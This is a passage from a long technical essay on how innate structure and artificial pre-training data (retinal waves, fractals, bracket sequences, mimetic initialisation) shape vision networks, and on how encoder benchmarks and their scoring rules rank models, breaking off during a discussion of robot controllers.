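Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning*, argues that most animal behaviour comes from the genome rather than from a clever learning algorithm. Colts walk within hours of birth and spiders are born ready to hunt, which leaves little time for learning. Deer mouse species dig burrows of different lengths and shapes, and young raised by another species still dig like their biological parents.

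But the human genome is much too small to specify the brain's wiring connection by connection. It has about 3 billion nucleotides, each of which can carry two bits, so it holds at most 6 billion bits, or less than a gigabyte. The brain has about 10¹¹ neurons with at least 1,000 connections each. Naming one neuron out of 10¹¹ takes log₂ 10¹¹ ≈ 37 bits, so listing the target of every connection would take

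10¹¹ × 1,000 × 37 = 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits

That is about 600,000 times what the genome can hold, even if it encoded nothing else. The worm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons and about 7,000 connections, which its genome could list in full. In larger animals, the genome has to encode rules for growing a brain instead, and Zador calls this limit the *genomic bottleneck*.

The evidence for innate ability comes from the colts and the deer mice. The calculation constrains the form that ability can take, because whatever evolution passes on must be compressible. It does not by itself show that much is innate, since a short rule such as "connect to your four nearest neighbours" can wire a network of any size, and so can a rule that leaves most connections to be set by experience.

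Zador suggests that the genome's limited capacity may help, because wiring rules short enough to fit in it are more likely to work in new situations. For example, the visual and auditory parts of the cortex have quite similar wiring. In ordinary transfer learning, by contrast, engineers copy all or most of a network's weights.

### A network generated from a small genome

In *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024) modeled the bottleneck with a small "genomic" network that generates the weights of a larger one. Each neuron in the larger network has a binary label. The small network takes the labels of two neurons, a total of 20 digits in the simplest case, and outputs the weight of the connection between them. Running it once for every pair generates all the weights of the larger network.

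To find a good genome, they trained the larger network briefly on its task, then trained the small one to reproduce the resulting weights. The small network's imperfect copy became the starting point for the next round. After 500 rounds on handwritten digits, a genome of 1,973 numbers could generate a network of 636,010, 322 times as many. The generated network recognised 94% of test digits before any training, compared with about 98% for a fully trained network and 10% for guessing. A network generated from a genome of 613 numbers still recognised 79%.

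A network whose initial weights came from a genome 92 times smaller than itself started at 76% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten categories, compared with 89% after full training. With further training, it followed the same curve as a network with random initial weights, only from a later point, so the genome did not make it learn faster.

Results are mixed on whether the compressed knowledge is general. A network starting from the genome evolved on digits learned to recognise clothing slightly more slowly than one starting from random weights. The genome evolved on photographs helped with house numbers as much as copying all the uncompressed weights did. When Shuvaev and colleagues transferred only the first layer, the network using the genome's version reached 50% accuracy after 3.2 passes through the data, compared with 4.8 for a direct copy. Transferring only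 the last two layers slowed learning.

This agrees with Yosinski and colleagues' finding that early layers transfer better than late ones, and it supports a limited form of Zador's suggestion. Compression can make reusable early features more useful, but it does not teach a network trained on digits to recognize clothes. Shuvaev and colleagues acknowledge that the model is also far from biology. It adjusts each genome to match what the network has just learned, whereas animals do not write what they learn into their genes. Its compression is also thousands of times milder than the human genome would require.

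### Categories in the brains of two-month-olds

Direct evidence about human infants is hard to get because babies have to be awake, content and fairly still in a scanner. O'Doherty, Dineen and colleagues (2026), in *Infants have rich visual categories in ventrotemporal cortex*, obtained usable brain scans from an unusually large number of infants (101 two-month-olds and 44 nine-month-olds), as well as 17 adults. During the scans, participants looked at 36 pictures, three from each of 12 categories, including cats, trees, food and shopping carts. The researchers left out faces, for which people probably have specialised mechanisms.

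For each brain region, the researchers made a table showing how similar the activity patterns were for each pair of pictures. They then correlated the infants' average table with the adults'. A correlation of 1 would mean that the pairs had the same order of similarity in both groups.

| Region | Two months and adults | Nine months and adults |
|---|---|---|
| Early visual cortex | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Ventral visual cortex | 0.58 | 0.65 |
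| Lateral object-selective cortex | 0.12 | 0.30 |

The ventral cortex, on the underside of the brain, is important for recognising objects. In two-month-old infants, its responses to pictures from the same category were already more alike than its responses to pictures from different categories. It also distinguished animals from objects, though weakly. O'Doherty and colleagues compared its responses with an ideal pattern that separates only these two groups, after allowing for the pictures' size, elongation, colour and compactness. The correlation was 0.20 at two months, 0.55 at nine months and 0.66 in adults.

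The lateral region, which comes earlier in the usual order of processing, showed no such organisation in infants. Signal quality there was similar to that in the early visual cortex, so O'Doherty and colleagues conclude that the region really was immature. Categories therefore do not appear to develop step by step from the simplest areas to the most complex.

They also compared the infants' tables with tables made from AlexNet, the kind of network that won the 2012 ImageNet competition. AlexNet matched the infants' visual cortex better when it had been trained, with or without labels, than when it was untrained. The ventral cortex matched the deeper layers best at every age.

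Babies may respond to cats as a category without knowing what a cat is. Pictures of cats have more in common than the four measured properties, and in all three age groups the responses to a rubber duck grouped it with the animals. O'Doherty and colleagues also chose the pictures partly because they produced strong, distinct responses in adults, which may have made adult-like categories easier to find.

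The study also does not show that the categories are innate. The babies were on average 2.4 months old, counting from their due date. If they were awake for eight hours a day, they had been looking at the world for nearly 600 hours. The match with a trained network does not settle the question, because evolution and experience could both lead to the same useful features. O'Doherty and colleagues leave the question open, though they point out that young infants see little detail and little colour, which makes rapid learning harder. Shopping carts are too recent for evolution to have prepared infants to recognise them, so any innate contribution to that category must come through features that carts share with other objects. Scans soon after birth would be more informative.

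### Are helpless infants pre-training?

Rhodri Cusack, last author of the scanning study, had already proposed that infancy is a kind of pre-training. In *Helpless infants are learning a foundation model*, Cusack, Ranzato and Charvet (2024) note that human babies can do very little, even though their brains are fairly mature at birth compared with those of other animals. A *foundation model* is a large network trained on broad data and then adapted to many tasks, and they suggest that infants are at the first of these stages. They think infants learn from the statistics of what they see and hear, forming representations that are "not yet connected to outputs and are therefore not acted upon", and that this lets them learn later skills faster.

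Zettersten, Foushee and Goddu (2025), in *‘Helpless’ infants are active, goal-directed agents*, agree that infants learn from statistical regularities but deny that this happens in a separate stage before action. Newborns learn how their own actions affect what happens, and within weeks they direct their cries at caregivers. By three months, infants' own experience of acting changes what they expect other people to do. By three or four months, language affects which categories they form, so the learning is not purely visual or free of labels.

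They also object that infants seem helpless only by adult standards. Newborns obtain food and care by turning towards the breast, seeking eye contact and smiling. The long period of dependence may therefore serve social learning. Finally, they argue that if helplessness were valuable training time, children who start moving early should do worse later, but earlier walkers tend to talk earlier.

The last argument is the weakest, because children differ in many ways that could speed up both walking and talking, and even an early walker has had months of visual experience. The evidence about action is more damaging, since it contradicts the claim that the representations are not acted upon. But it is compatible with a looser version of the proposal, in which infants learn a good deal about the visual world without labels while also acting on it. Acting may even improve what they learn. Unlike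 a network trained on stored video, a baby who turns a cup chooses the next view, and the baby also knows what caused the change.

### How much one child's video can teach a network

If infants can learn their visual skills from ordinary experience, there is less need to suppose that those skills are innate. In *Learning high-level visual representations from a child's perspective without strong inductive biases*, Orhan and Lake (2023) tested how much a general-purpose network can learn from such experience. They used recordings from head-mounted cameras worn by three children aged 6 to 31 months. The longest set, from one child, lasts 194 hours, or about 16 days of 12 waking hours each.

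They trained several networks on each child's video. Most were vision transformers, which had no built-in information about objects or about which patches of an image are neighbours. DINO was the best training method. They then froze the encoders, tested them on seven classification tasks and two segmentation tasks, and expressed each score as a percentage of what the same network achieved after DINO training on all of ImageNet.

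| Training data | Average relative score |
|---|---|
| All of ImageNet | 100% |
| 200 hours of short, varied YouTube clips | 74.5% |
| One child's video, 194 hours | 69.7% |
| A tenth of ImageNet | 69.7% |
| 200 hours of adults' head-camera video | 65.6% |
| None (random weights) | 18.6% |

The networks trained on the other two children's videos scored 66.5% and 64.5%. The encoder trained on the first child's video also grouped ImageNet's categories into broad kinds, such as dogs, birds and vehicles, without any labels. A network can therefore learn much of what these tests require from a few hundred hours of video of one child's surroundings. The Zero-shot World Model learned about motion and depth from similar recordings, which supports the same conclusion for those abilities.

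The encoders trained on the children's videos handled objects less well than the ImageNet encoder. They relied more on the background and had more trouble locating small objects. Orhan and Lake also trained generative networks to complete the bottom half of a picture. These usually got an object's colour, texture and rough outline right, but not details such as a dog's legs. Orhan and Lake conclude that an innate ability to separate objects from their surroundings may be unnecessary, but they cannot yet rule out a need for it. Children see far more than 194 hours of the world, so training on more video might fix these weaknesses.

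The experiment may also overestimate what infants could learn from scratch. The recordings begin at six months, when a child can already look at and handle things, so what the camera recorded depended partly on abilities the child already had. DINO also relies on image edits that people chose, and it is unclear whether anything in a child's brain plays the same role. Gradient descent is also an implausible account of how brains learn. A network can learn without innate knowledge of objects, so such knowledge is not strictly necessary, but a child may still have it.

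### Innate structure and survival

Innate structure resembles pre-training in some respects. Both give a learner useful organisation before it meets a particular problem, and both can arise without labels. The early stages also seem to be the most general in both. Shuvaev and colleagues note that cells in the lower visual system respond in similar ways across species, while the higher stages are more specialised.

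Zador describes two imaginary species that perform equally well as adults. One starts at 98% of adult performance, while the other starts at 50% and needs a month to learn the rest. The first will outcompete the second because more of its young survive that month. Learning is an advantage only if it leads to better performance in the end, for instance when conditions change within an animal's lifetime. A fruit-eating animal can inherit a tendency to look for trees, but it has to learn where the local groves are. Zador infers that selection favours animals that learn only what they need to survive.

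Innate visual structure favors some tasks over others. Mice react to a looming shadow, which may be a bird of prey. *Complex computation from developmental priors* gives the examples of newly hatched turtles heading for the sea and humans responding to face-like shapes even in the womb. Even the retinal waves that imitate optic flow prepare a mouse specifically for the motion it will see when it runs forward.

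Selection for particular tasks can produce visual features that are useful for many others. Finding food, avoiding predators and recognising relatives all require detecting edges, positions and motion, so selection for any one of these tasks would favour those features. People also learn to read, although writing is too recent for the visual system to have evolved for it. But inherited features help with a new task only to the extent that it shares requirements with the old ones. A radiologist needs years of training to find faint lesions on scans despite having inherited an excellent visual system, and an encoder modelled on that system would have no special advantage in finding them.

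## Giving an artificial network structure before it sees images

An artificial network inherits no structure, so its designers decide how much to give it before training it on photographs. They can build structure into the connections, choose starting weights that follow a known pattern, or train the network on artificial images such as simulated retinal waves and fractals. Experiments with these methods also help explain ordinary pre-training. If a network pre-trained on fractals learns to classify cars almost as well as one pre-trained on photographs, most of what the photographs contributed was probably not knowledge of cars.

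### Structure in the connections

A convolutional layer moves a small filter across the image and calculates the same weighted sum at every position. This builds in the assumptions that nearby pixels are related and that a pattern can appear anywhere. ResNet-18's first layer has 64 filters, each covering 7 by 7 pixels in three colours, so it has only 9,408 weights. If each of its outputs had a separate weight for every number in the image, the layer would have about 121 billion.

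Such a layer responds to some visual structure even with random weights. Suppose a row of pixels has brightness values 10, 10, 10, 90, 90 and 90, and a filter has the random weights 0.7, −0.1 and −0.4. Its outputs are 2, −30, −38 and 18, so they change sharply around the edge. If the edge moves one pixel to the right, the pattern of outputs moves with it. Later layers combine outputs from neighbouring positions, so receptive fields grow with depth, as they do in the visual cortex.

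This may be why untrained convolutional networks resemble the visual cortex more than expected. Truzzi and Cusack (2020), in *Convolutional Neural Networks as a Model of Visual Activity in the Brain*, compared versions of AlexNet with activity in the inferior temporal cortex, which is important for recognising objects. They concluded that the architecture contributed more to the similarity than the learned weights did. *Cognitive Neural Architecture Search Reveals Hierarchical Entailment* used an automated search to find convolutional designs that, with random weights, matched brain data better than trained classifiers did. But the search selected designs for this match, which favoured them in the comparison.

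Other measurements give a weaker result. In *Untrained CNNs Exceed Backpropagation in V1 Alignment at High Evaluation Resolution* (2026), an untrained network matched the primary visual cortex better than a trained one when the images were 224 pixels wide, but not at 32 pixels, the size used in training. Even at the larger size, the untrained network's correlation with the brain data was only 0.053. O'Doherty and colleagues, by contrast, found that training improved AlexNet's match with infants' visual cortex.

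Resembling the cortex doesn't make a network useful either. The untrained network in the 2026 comparison classified 10% of test images correctly, compared with 75% for the trained one. Part of that gap comes from the untrained network's last layer, which was random too.

### Starting weights that imitate a trained network

Vision transformers have much less built-in structure than convolutional networks. Their design doesn't connect an image patch more closely to its neighbour than to a patch in the opposite corner. Convolutional networks do far better on small datasets. Trockman and Kolter reduced this disadvantage in *Mimetic Initialization of Self-Attention Layers* (2023) by changing only the transformers' starting weights.

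A transformer exchanges information between patches through *attention*. If xᵢ is the list of features for patch i, the layer gives every other patch j a score

sᵢⱼ = xᵢ W_Q W_Kᵀ xⱼᵀ / √k

where W_Q and W_K are tables of weights and k is a fixed size. It converts the scores into percentages, averages the patches using these percentages, multiplies the average by two more tables, W_V and W_proj, and adds the result to patch i's own features.

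Trockman and Kolter looked at transformers trained on ImageNet and noticed a pattern. The product W_Q W_Kᵀ often resembled a positive multiple of the identity matrix I, which leaves a list of numbers unchanged. The product W_V W_proj resembled a negative multiple. They therefore chose starting weights so that

W_Q W_Kᵀ ≈ 0.7 Z₁ + 0.7 I

W_V W_proj ≈ 0.4 Z₂ − 0.4 I

where Z₁ and Z₂ are random. With the identity in the middle, the score is high for patches with similar features. These features include a code for the patch's position, and neighbouring patches have similar codes. Suppose three patches in a row have the position codes (1, 0), (0.8, 0.6) and (0, 1). Ignoring the image content, the random part and the scaling, the first patch's scores are 1, 0.8 and 0, which become 46%, 37% and 17%. The network therefore starts by mixing nearby patches, somewhat as a convolution does.

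The minus sign makes each patch subtract part of its surroundings. Trockman and Kolter suggest that this works like a crude edge detector. Changing the sign to plus lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 91.4% to 89.7%.

With ordinary random weights, the same small transformer reached 86.7%. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 categories of small photographs, the new starting weights raised accuracy from 60.9% to 67.3%. On ImageNet, the gain was 4.1 points with a short training recipe and about half a point with a longer one designed for transformers. The advantage didn't grow when Trockman and Kolter removed training images from CIFAR-10, though they had expected it to. The method may therefore do more to make transformers easier to train than to replace missing data.

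They also copied the attention weights and position codes from a network trained on ImageNet, and reached 91.2%. So for this task, a formula with four adjustable numbers was as good a starting point for the attention layers as the trained weights. This is an extreme case of the compression that Zador describes in the genome. The formula still depends indirectly on photographs, because Trockman and Kolter found the pattern in networks trained on them. It also leaves out the MLP layers, which process each patch separately and are the subject of *Mimetic Initialization of MLPs* (2026).

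### A transformer trained on retinal waves

A network can also learn its weights from simulated prenatal activity instead of having them set by formula. Pandey, Wood and Wood (2026), in *Transformers Self-Organize Like Newborn Visual Systems When Trained in Prenatal Worlds*, trained small transformers of four to six layers this way. They set a retinal-wave simulator to match recordings from chicks and generated up to 160,000 frames of 64 by 64 pixels. Training with a contrastive loss made the features of frames from the same 300 milliseconds (three frames) more similar and those of frames from different moments less similar.

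Pandey and colleagues then froze the networks and looked for three properties of newborn visual systems. To test for edge sensitivity, they used striped images at ten orientations, 10 degrees apart, and measured how similar a layer's features were for each pair. In a layer that represents orientation, similarity should fall as the angle between the stripes grows. They compared each layer with an ideal pattern in which similarity halves with every 10 degrees. No layer of the untrained networks followed this pattern, but the early layers followed it closely after training on the waves.

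To test shape sensitivity, they used 16 objects that combined four shapes with four colours. Untrained networks produced similar features for objects of the same colour. Trained networks grouped the objects by shape, especially in the later layers, and did the same with a second set of more realistic objects.

Finally, Pandey and colleagues calculated the region of pixels that most affected the features at the centre of each layer. This region widened with depth in the trained networks, as receptive fields do in the brain, but hardly changed in size in the untrained ones. All three properties became stronger as the number of frames rose from 10,000 to 160,000.

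As a control, they trained networks on the same frames in scrambled order, and none of the three properties appeared. Only the order differed, so the organisation depended on how the waves move.

Pandey and colleagues go too far in concluding that it is "unnecessary to postulate a central role for genes" in organising the visual system. Their experiment is good evidence that waves and a general learning rule can produce such organisation, but animals may not produce it that way. Hagihara and colleagues' work suggests that orientation selectivity can develop without neuronal activity, and the waves are a product of genes. The change from colour to shape may simply occur because waves have shapes but no colours, so training on them does not teach a network to tell colours apart.

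### Whether the waves help with later tasks

Pandey and colleagues did not test whether their networks then learned visual tasks any better. Two earlier studies tested this with convolutional networks, which already have local filters and widening receptive fields.

Ligeralde, Kuang and colleagues (2023), in *Unsupervised learning on spontaneous retinal activity leads to efficient neural representation geometry*, used about 60,000 frames recorded from the retinas of newborn mice, as well as simulated waves. They trained a ResNet-18 to give similar features to consecutive frames, then froze it and trained a linear head. The largest gain was in recognising ten particular images when they were shifted by up to 16 pixels. Classification of ordinary photographs improved only slightly.

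The pattern makes sense because consecutive frames show much the same wave in slightly different places. Matching them teaches the encoder to ignore small shifts, but gives it no information about what cats look like. When Ligeralde and colleagues shuffled the frames, the encoder learned features that were worse than random ones for recognising shifted images. Real and simulated waves worked about equally well.

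In *ReWaRD*, a 2023 study, the training was supervised and used single frames. The researchers gave each combination of simulator settings, such as the waves' size and speed, its own class label. They trained a ResNet-50 to identify the settings, then fine-tuned the whole network on photographs:

| Pre-training | Accuracy on CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|
| None | 60.3% |
| Retinal waves, 1,024 classes | 70.0% |
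| Retinal waves, 4,096 classes | 72.3% |
| Fractals | 71.2% |
| ImageNet | 79.5% |

Pre-training on the larger set of waves gave nearly two thirds of the improvement that ImageNet did. When the researchers fine-tuned on all of ImageNet instead, the waves raised accuracy from 68.2% to 71.0%. But this gain depended on the learning rate, which sets how much gradient descent changes the network at each step. At a rate ten times higher, the network trained from scratch reached 72.4% and the one pre-trained on waves reached 71.8%. Pre-training on waves helped mainly when photographs were scarce, much as He and colleagues found when they pre-trained on ImageNet for object detection.

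### Fractals with labels from a formula

*ReWaRD* borrowed its labelling scheme from work on fractals. Hirokatsu Kataoka and colleagues introduced FractalDB, a collection of artificial fractal images, in *Pre-training without Natural Images* (2021). They chose fractals because a short equation can produce complex patterns that resemble natural forms.

Each fractal comes from a few rules for moving a point v, of the form

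v → Av + b

where A stretches, rotates or skews and b shifts. A program starts at (0, 0), picks one of the rules at random, moves the point, plots it, and repeats this many times. Suppose there are three rules, each moving the point halfway towards a different corner of a triangle with corners at (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1). Picking the second, third and first corners in turn gives (0.5, 0), (0.25, 0.5) and (0.125, 0.25). After thousands of steps, the points form a triangle made of smaller triangles, which are themselves made of still smaller ones.

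The numbers in the rules define a class, so every image has an exact label without human labelling. The standard FractalDB has 1,000 classes with 1,000 images each. Images in the same class differ by small changes to the numbers, by flips, and by the small patches used to draw the points. According to *Can Vision Transformers Learn without Natural Images?* (2021), a ResNet-50 pre-trained on these images did better in some comparisons than one pre-trained on ImageNet or on labelled photographs of places.

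Nakamura, Tadokoro and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Backwards*, reduced the 1,000 formulas to one. They added small random amounts, at most 0.05 in either direction, to the numbers in its rules. This produced 1,000 versions of the fractal, many of which a person cannot tell apart. A small transformer learned to identify the version, and the researchers then fine-tuned it on photographs:

| Pre-training | CIFAR-100 | Car models | Flowers | PASCAL VOC |
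|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.1% | 13.7% | 71.4% | 56.2% |
| Versions of one fractal | 84.2% | 84.5% | 97.4% | 80.5% |
| FractalDB, 1 million images | 81.6% | 86.0% | 98.3% | 80.6% |
| ImageNet, 1,000 images with labels | 76.9% | 57.3% | 94.8% | 73.8% |
| ImageNet, masked autoencoder | 85.8% | 86.6% | 96.3% | 83.3% |
| ImageNet, all images with labels | 85.5% | 89.9% | 99.4% | 88.7% |

Pre-training on versions of a single fractal worked better than pre-training on 1,000 labelled photographs on all four tasks, and on car models it brought accuracy close to that of full ImageNet pre-training. The gain over no pre-training was large partly because transformers learn badly from small datasets. With a larger transformer and all of ImageNet for fine-tuning, accuracy rose from 79.8% to 82.1%, compared with 81.8% after pre-training on 14 million labelled photographs.

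The versions have to differ enough for the network to tell them apart. When Nakamura and colleagues made the changes to the fractal ten times smaller, accuracy on CIFAR-100 dropped from 84.2% to 19.9%, far below the accuracy of a network trained from random weights.

Pre-training on many stretched, rotated and skewed versions of the outlines in a single photograph gave about 82% accuracy on CIFAR-100, averaged over five photographs tried separately. Irregular, rubber-like distortions of the same outlines gave only 37%. A network seems to learn something useful from telling apart regular geometric changes to a structured shape, whether or not the shape depicts anything.

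Class labels record that two images come from different formulas, but not whether the formulas are nearly the same. *FDSML* (2026) proposes using the distances between the formulas' numbers as the training target instead.

### What kind of noise works

Pure noise is a useful comparison because it has no shapes. Nakamura and colleagues replaced the fractal with an image of Gaussian noise and varied the noise's mean and spread. After fine-tuning, accuracy on CIFAR-100 was 1.1%, about the same as guessing among 100 categories.

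Noise with more structure does work for pre-training. In *Learning to See by Looking at Noise*, Baradad, Wulff and colleagues (2021) trained encoders contrastively on images from simple random processes, including untrained image generators and graphics programs. They found that the images must share certain structural properties with real ones but can otherwise look unrealistic.

They also found that diversity is very important, which is hard to reconcile with the success of a single fractal. The training objectives may explain the difference. Contrastive learning trains an encoder to tell images apart, and if the images all differ in the same obvious way, the encoder can do so without learning much else. Nakamura and colleagues' task is hard because the images are so similar.

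Random noise can also help as a training target. *Target noise* (2026) trained networks to output random noise before training them on a real task, which they then learned substantially faster than networks starting from standard random weights. Because the noise targets contain no information about vision, some of the speed that people attribute to pre-training may have nothing to do with images. Almost any kind of training may move the weights to a place where gradient descent works better.

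### Training a vision network on brackets

Shinnick, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Can You Learn to See Without Images?*, went further and pre-trained vision transformers without images. The training data were sequences of 64 kinds of brackets, with every opening bracket closed in the right order. They hid half of the closing brackets, and the network had to restore them. In the sequence ( [ ] { } _ , for example, the missing symbol has to be a closing round bracket. To work this out, the network must track which brackets are still open and in what order they opened.

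Each symbol takes the place of an image patch. Shinnick and colleagues bypassed the layer that normally reads patches and gave each kind of bracket a fixed random list of numbers instead. After this warm-up, they discarded those lists and trained the whole network on photographs in the usual way. The warm-up used 3.8 million sequences, 1% of the number of training examples in a full ImageNet run.

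| Starting point | ImageNet | CIFAR-100 | STL-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 77.5% | 68.5% | 60.5% |
| Mimetic initialisation | 78.7% | 70.7% | 65.4% |
| Fractals, short warm-up | 78.1% | 64.6% | 58.6% |
| Brackets | 79.2% | 72.0% | 66.5% |

STL-10 is a set of photographs in ten categories, with few labelled images. With the brackets, the network could match ordinary ImageNet training while seeing 28% fewer images. The advantage remained after pre-training on ImageNet and fine-tuning on CIFAR-100, where the brackets raised accuracy from 87.5% to 89.2%.

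The fractals' poor results here do not contradict Nakamura and colleagues' findings. To make the warm-up comparison fair, Shinnick and colleagues limited the number of fractals and reset the layer that reads patches. A network trained on images would keep some of its simplest visual features in that layer.

Controls on CIFAR-100 show that the benefit of the brackets depends on nesting, and not only on practice at filling in symbols. Shuffling the symbols within each sequence lowered accuracy to 67.2%, below the 68.5% for random weights. Sequences that repeat themselves, such as abcabc, gave 66.4%, and brackets that close in any order gave 70.1%.

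Shinnick and colleagues also scrambled the weights within each layer after the warm-up, which preserves their sizes but destroys any learned pattern. Accuracy was then 69.5%. About one point of the 3.5-point gain therefore came from the weights' sizes, and the rest came from their arrangement.

Most of the warm-up's benefit comes from the later layers. Keeping only the last four of the transformer's twelve layers from the warm-up gave 71.7%, almost the full benefit, while keeping only the first four gave 68.9%. In ordinary visual pre-training, by contrast, early layers transfer best. Shinnick and colleagues suggest that the network learns general ways of relating items, which later help it combine image patches. They don't know why the later layers benefit most, and they tested only image classification, so the effect on tasks such as segmentation is unknown.

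### What natural images still add

These experiments separate some of the things a network can learn from photographs. Edges, outlines and the effects of moving or stretching a shape are common to most scenes, and a network can learn about them from fractals or waves, but it can learn what a dog or a bus looks like only from pictures of such things.

Nakamura and colleagues' results mostly fit this division. On PASCAL VOC, a dataset of everyday objects, pre-training on labelled ImageNet beat the single fractal by 8.2 points. Its lead was only 1.2 points on detecting eye disease in photographs of the retina, and on finding cancer in images of tissue both scored 82.7%. Training from scratch scored 66.9% and 74.4% on these two medical tasks. But ImageNet also beat the fractal by three points on counting objects in computer-generated scenes, where knowledge of dogs and buses should hardly matter,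 so photographs may teach more about layout than fractals do.

When Nakamura and colleagues trained a linear probe on the first one, two or three layers of the frozen transformer, the features learned from the single fractal worked better on CIFAR-100 than those learned from ImageNet's labels. Yosinski and colleagues had found that early layers transfer almost perfectly between sets of photographs. The fractal result suggests that many of the features in those layers can be learned without photographs.

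Nearly all of the high accuracies in this work come from fine-tuning, in which the network also learns from thousands of labelled photographs. A frozen encoder can't learn from those photographs. Birchfield's linear head could separate cats from trucks with 30 examples because the ImageNet features it used already contained the relevant differences. Training on fractals or waves does not require an encoder to represent those differences, and in Ligeralde and colleagues' test with a frozen encoder, pre-training on waves barely improved classification. Artificial data therefore replace photographs better as a starting point for further training than as a source of finished features.

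Line drawings fall in between. In *Learning More by Seeing Less*, Li, Liu and Lee (2025) converted the STL-10 photographs into line drawings, trained a network to name the objects in them, and then continued training on the original photographs. Accuracy on photographs was 73.6% with the drawings and 68.8% without them. However, training on the drawings alone taught the network outlines that it could not find in photographs. It recognised 62.6% of drawings but only 10.7% of colour photographs, little better than guessing.

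Artificial data also lack some general properties of scenes, which a network must learn later. The waves and the single fractal, for instance, contain no colour. After the *ReWaRD* network trained on waves, its first layer contained many filters for edges at different angles. Most of these filters remained after fine-tuning on ImageNet, during which some also became sensitive to colour.

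## Testing whether features are general, and adapting them to a task

A network pre-trained on fractals can do well after fine-tuning and poorly when frozen, so whether its features count as general depends partly on the test. Most tests try an encoder on a fixed list of tasks and combine the scores. The Visual Task Adaptation Benchmark (VTAB), which Zhai and colleagues introduced in 2019, has 19 tasks. Seven use ordinary photographs, four use specialised images such as satellite pictures and tissue samples, and eight concern the structure of a scene, such as the number of objects. In the usual version, the tester can fine-tune the whole network on 1,000 labelled images per task.

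Other suites keep the encoder frozen and train only a head. This tests what information is already available in the encoder's features, whereas fine-tuning tests how good a starting point the encoder is. The two tests can give very different results. Mohan, Naganoor and colleagues (2026) note in *IRIS* that masked autoencoders reach only about 75% on ImageNet when frozen but are competitive after fine-tuning. The size of the head also affects the results, as the comparison of Pixio and DINOv3 on indoor depth showed.

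### How the scoring rule affects the ranking

Even with the same tasks and heads, two encoders can change places when the tasks get different weights. The scores in this example are invented:

| | Encoder A | Encoder B |
|---|---|---|
| Naming objects | 90 | 84 |
| Naming species | 80 | 76 |
| Estimating depth | 60 | 75 |
| Average, equal weights | 76.7 | 78.3 |
| Average, both naming tasks counted twice | 80.0 | 79.0 |

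Encoder B wins with equal weights because its lead on depth is large. Counting each naming task twice puts A ahead. If the two naming tasks have equal weight, B wins whenever depth makes up more than a quarter of the total weight.

The choice of average can also change which encoder comes first. *Where are we in the search for an Artificial Visual Cortex* (2023) introduced CortexBench, a suite of 17 robotics tasks from seven existing benchmarks, and recommends summarizing results by both average success rate and average rank. In the invented example, A comes first on two of the three tasks, so it has the better average rank (1.33 to 1.67), but its average score is lower. The two measures can disagree in practice too, since no encoder was best across all of CortexBench.

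Mohan and colleagues use a third rule. They tested six frozen encoders with about 300 million weights each on nine tasks, using heads without hidden layers. They then rescaled the scores on each task:

rescaled score = (score − worst score) / (best score − worst score)

The best of the six encoders on a task gets 1 and the worst gets 0. The pooled score is the average over the nine tasks, five of which appear here:

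| Encoder | Classification | Segmentation | Depth | Surface normals | Retrieval | Pooled score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 | 91.5% | 54.9 | 70.7% | 10.7% | 68.8% | 0.918 |
| DINOv2 | 89.7% | 47.7 | 62.9% | 9.5% | 53.1% | 0.628 |
| SigLIP 2 | 85.9% | 43.6 | 57.9% | 8.7% | 87.5% | 0.574 |
| DeiT III | 91.9% | 38.9 | 54.7% | 8.3% | 53.1% | 0.375 |
| MAE | 74.2% | 30.9 | 58.6% | 11.8% | 37.5% | 0.362 |
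| AIMv2 | 88.3% | 34.2 | 49.1% | 8.4% | 87.5% | 0.227 |

DeiT III learned from ImageNet's labels, and AIMv2 learned by predicting its training data piece by piece. DINOv3 has a clear overall lead, but it came first on only five of the nine tasks. Those five include all four tasks that involve finding or outlining objects, which make up 44% of the pooled score.

The order below first place is less certain. If retrieval counted twice, SigLIP 2 would overtake DINOv2, 0.616 to 0.597. The retrieval scores are all multiples of 1/32, which suggests that they come from only a few dozen pictures. Rescaling hides this because it gives an unreliable difference the same 0-to-1 range as a reliable one.

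### Whether different tasks need the same features

*Perceive, Ground, Reason, and Act* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2022) examined whether the same encoders do well on every task, in which case the choice of tasks would hardly matter. It tested seven frozen encoders on 11 tasks, ranging from depth estimation to answering questions and controlling a simulated robot arm. For each pair of tasks, it calculated how strongly the seven encoders' scores were correlated.

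Most of the correlations were high. Estimating the camera's position and reconstructing a 3D shape from a single picture were less correlated with the other tasks. Estimating the camera's position was still correlated with controlling the robot arm, which also requires geometry.

However, some of the agreement between tasks comes from one of the seven encoders, which was trained on first-person video and did badly on most tasks. The published scores for navigation and question answering have a correlation of 0.82 across all seven encoders, but 0.47 without that one.

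A high correlation between scores on two tasks also doesn't mean that training for one helps with the other. Huang and colleagues report that an encoder fine-tuned on depth did much worse on other tasks, even though scores on depth and most other tasks tended to rise together. Two tasks can both benefit from a good general encoder and still need different information from it.

### Orientation as a sign of generality

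Mohan and colleagues looked for a property of the encoder itself that would predict how widely useful it is. They chose orientation because the primary visual cortex represents the angles of edges and sends its output to later areas that do very different jobs. They gave each encoder images of stripes at 36 angles, with several stripe widths and positions. For every pair of images, they compared the difference in features with the difference in angle. A layer scores close to 1 if its features differ more as the angles get further apart, and close to 0 if the differences in its features have little to do with angle.

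In most of the encoders, this score rose over the early layers and then fell. It stayed high until about 60% of the way through DINOv2 and DINOv3, but dropped within the first tenth of AIMv2 and was still rising at the last layer of the masked autoencoder. This fits the pooled scores, in which the two DINO encoders came first and second, and AIMv2 and the masked autoencoder came last. Mohan and colleagues suggest that a general encoder first builds up low-level features and later converts them into more meaningful ones.

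The idea is plausible, but the evidence is thin. It comes from only six encoders, and the explanation is flexible enough to account for poor results in opposite ways. AIMv2 can do badly by losing the pattern too early, and the masked autoencoder by keeping it too long. The layers differed in how much orientation dominated their features, but a linear readout could recover the angle almost perfectly from every layer tested. A low score therefore doesn't mean that the layer has discarded orientation.

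### Choosing an encoder for a robot

Someone building a large robot controller might first compare encoders on a small one to save money. In *Encoder Winners Do Not Reliably Transfer Across VLA Backbone Scale*, Zeng and She (2026) tested whether the results carry over to the larger controller. They used SmolVLA, with 450 million weights, and π0.5, with 3.3 billion, which both take pictures and written instructions and output movements. They replaced each controller's encoder with one of four others and trained only a linear layer connecting the new encoder to the rest of the controller.

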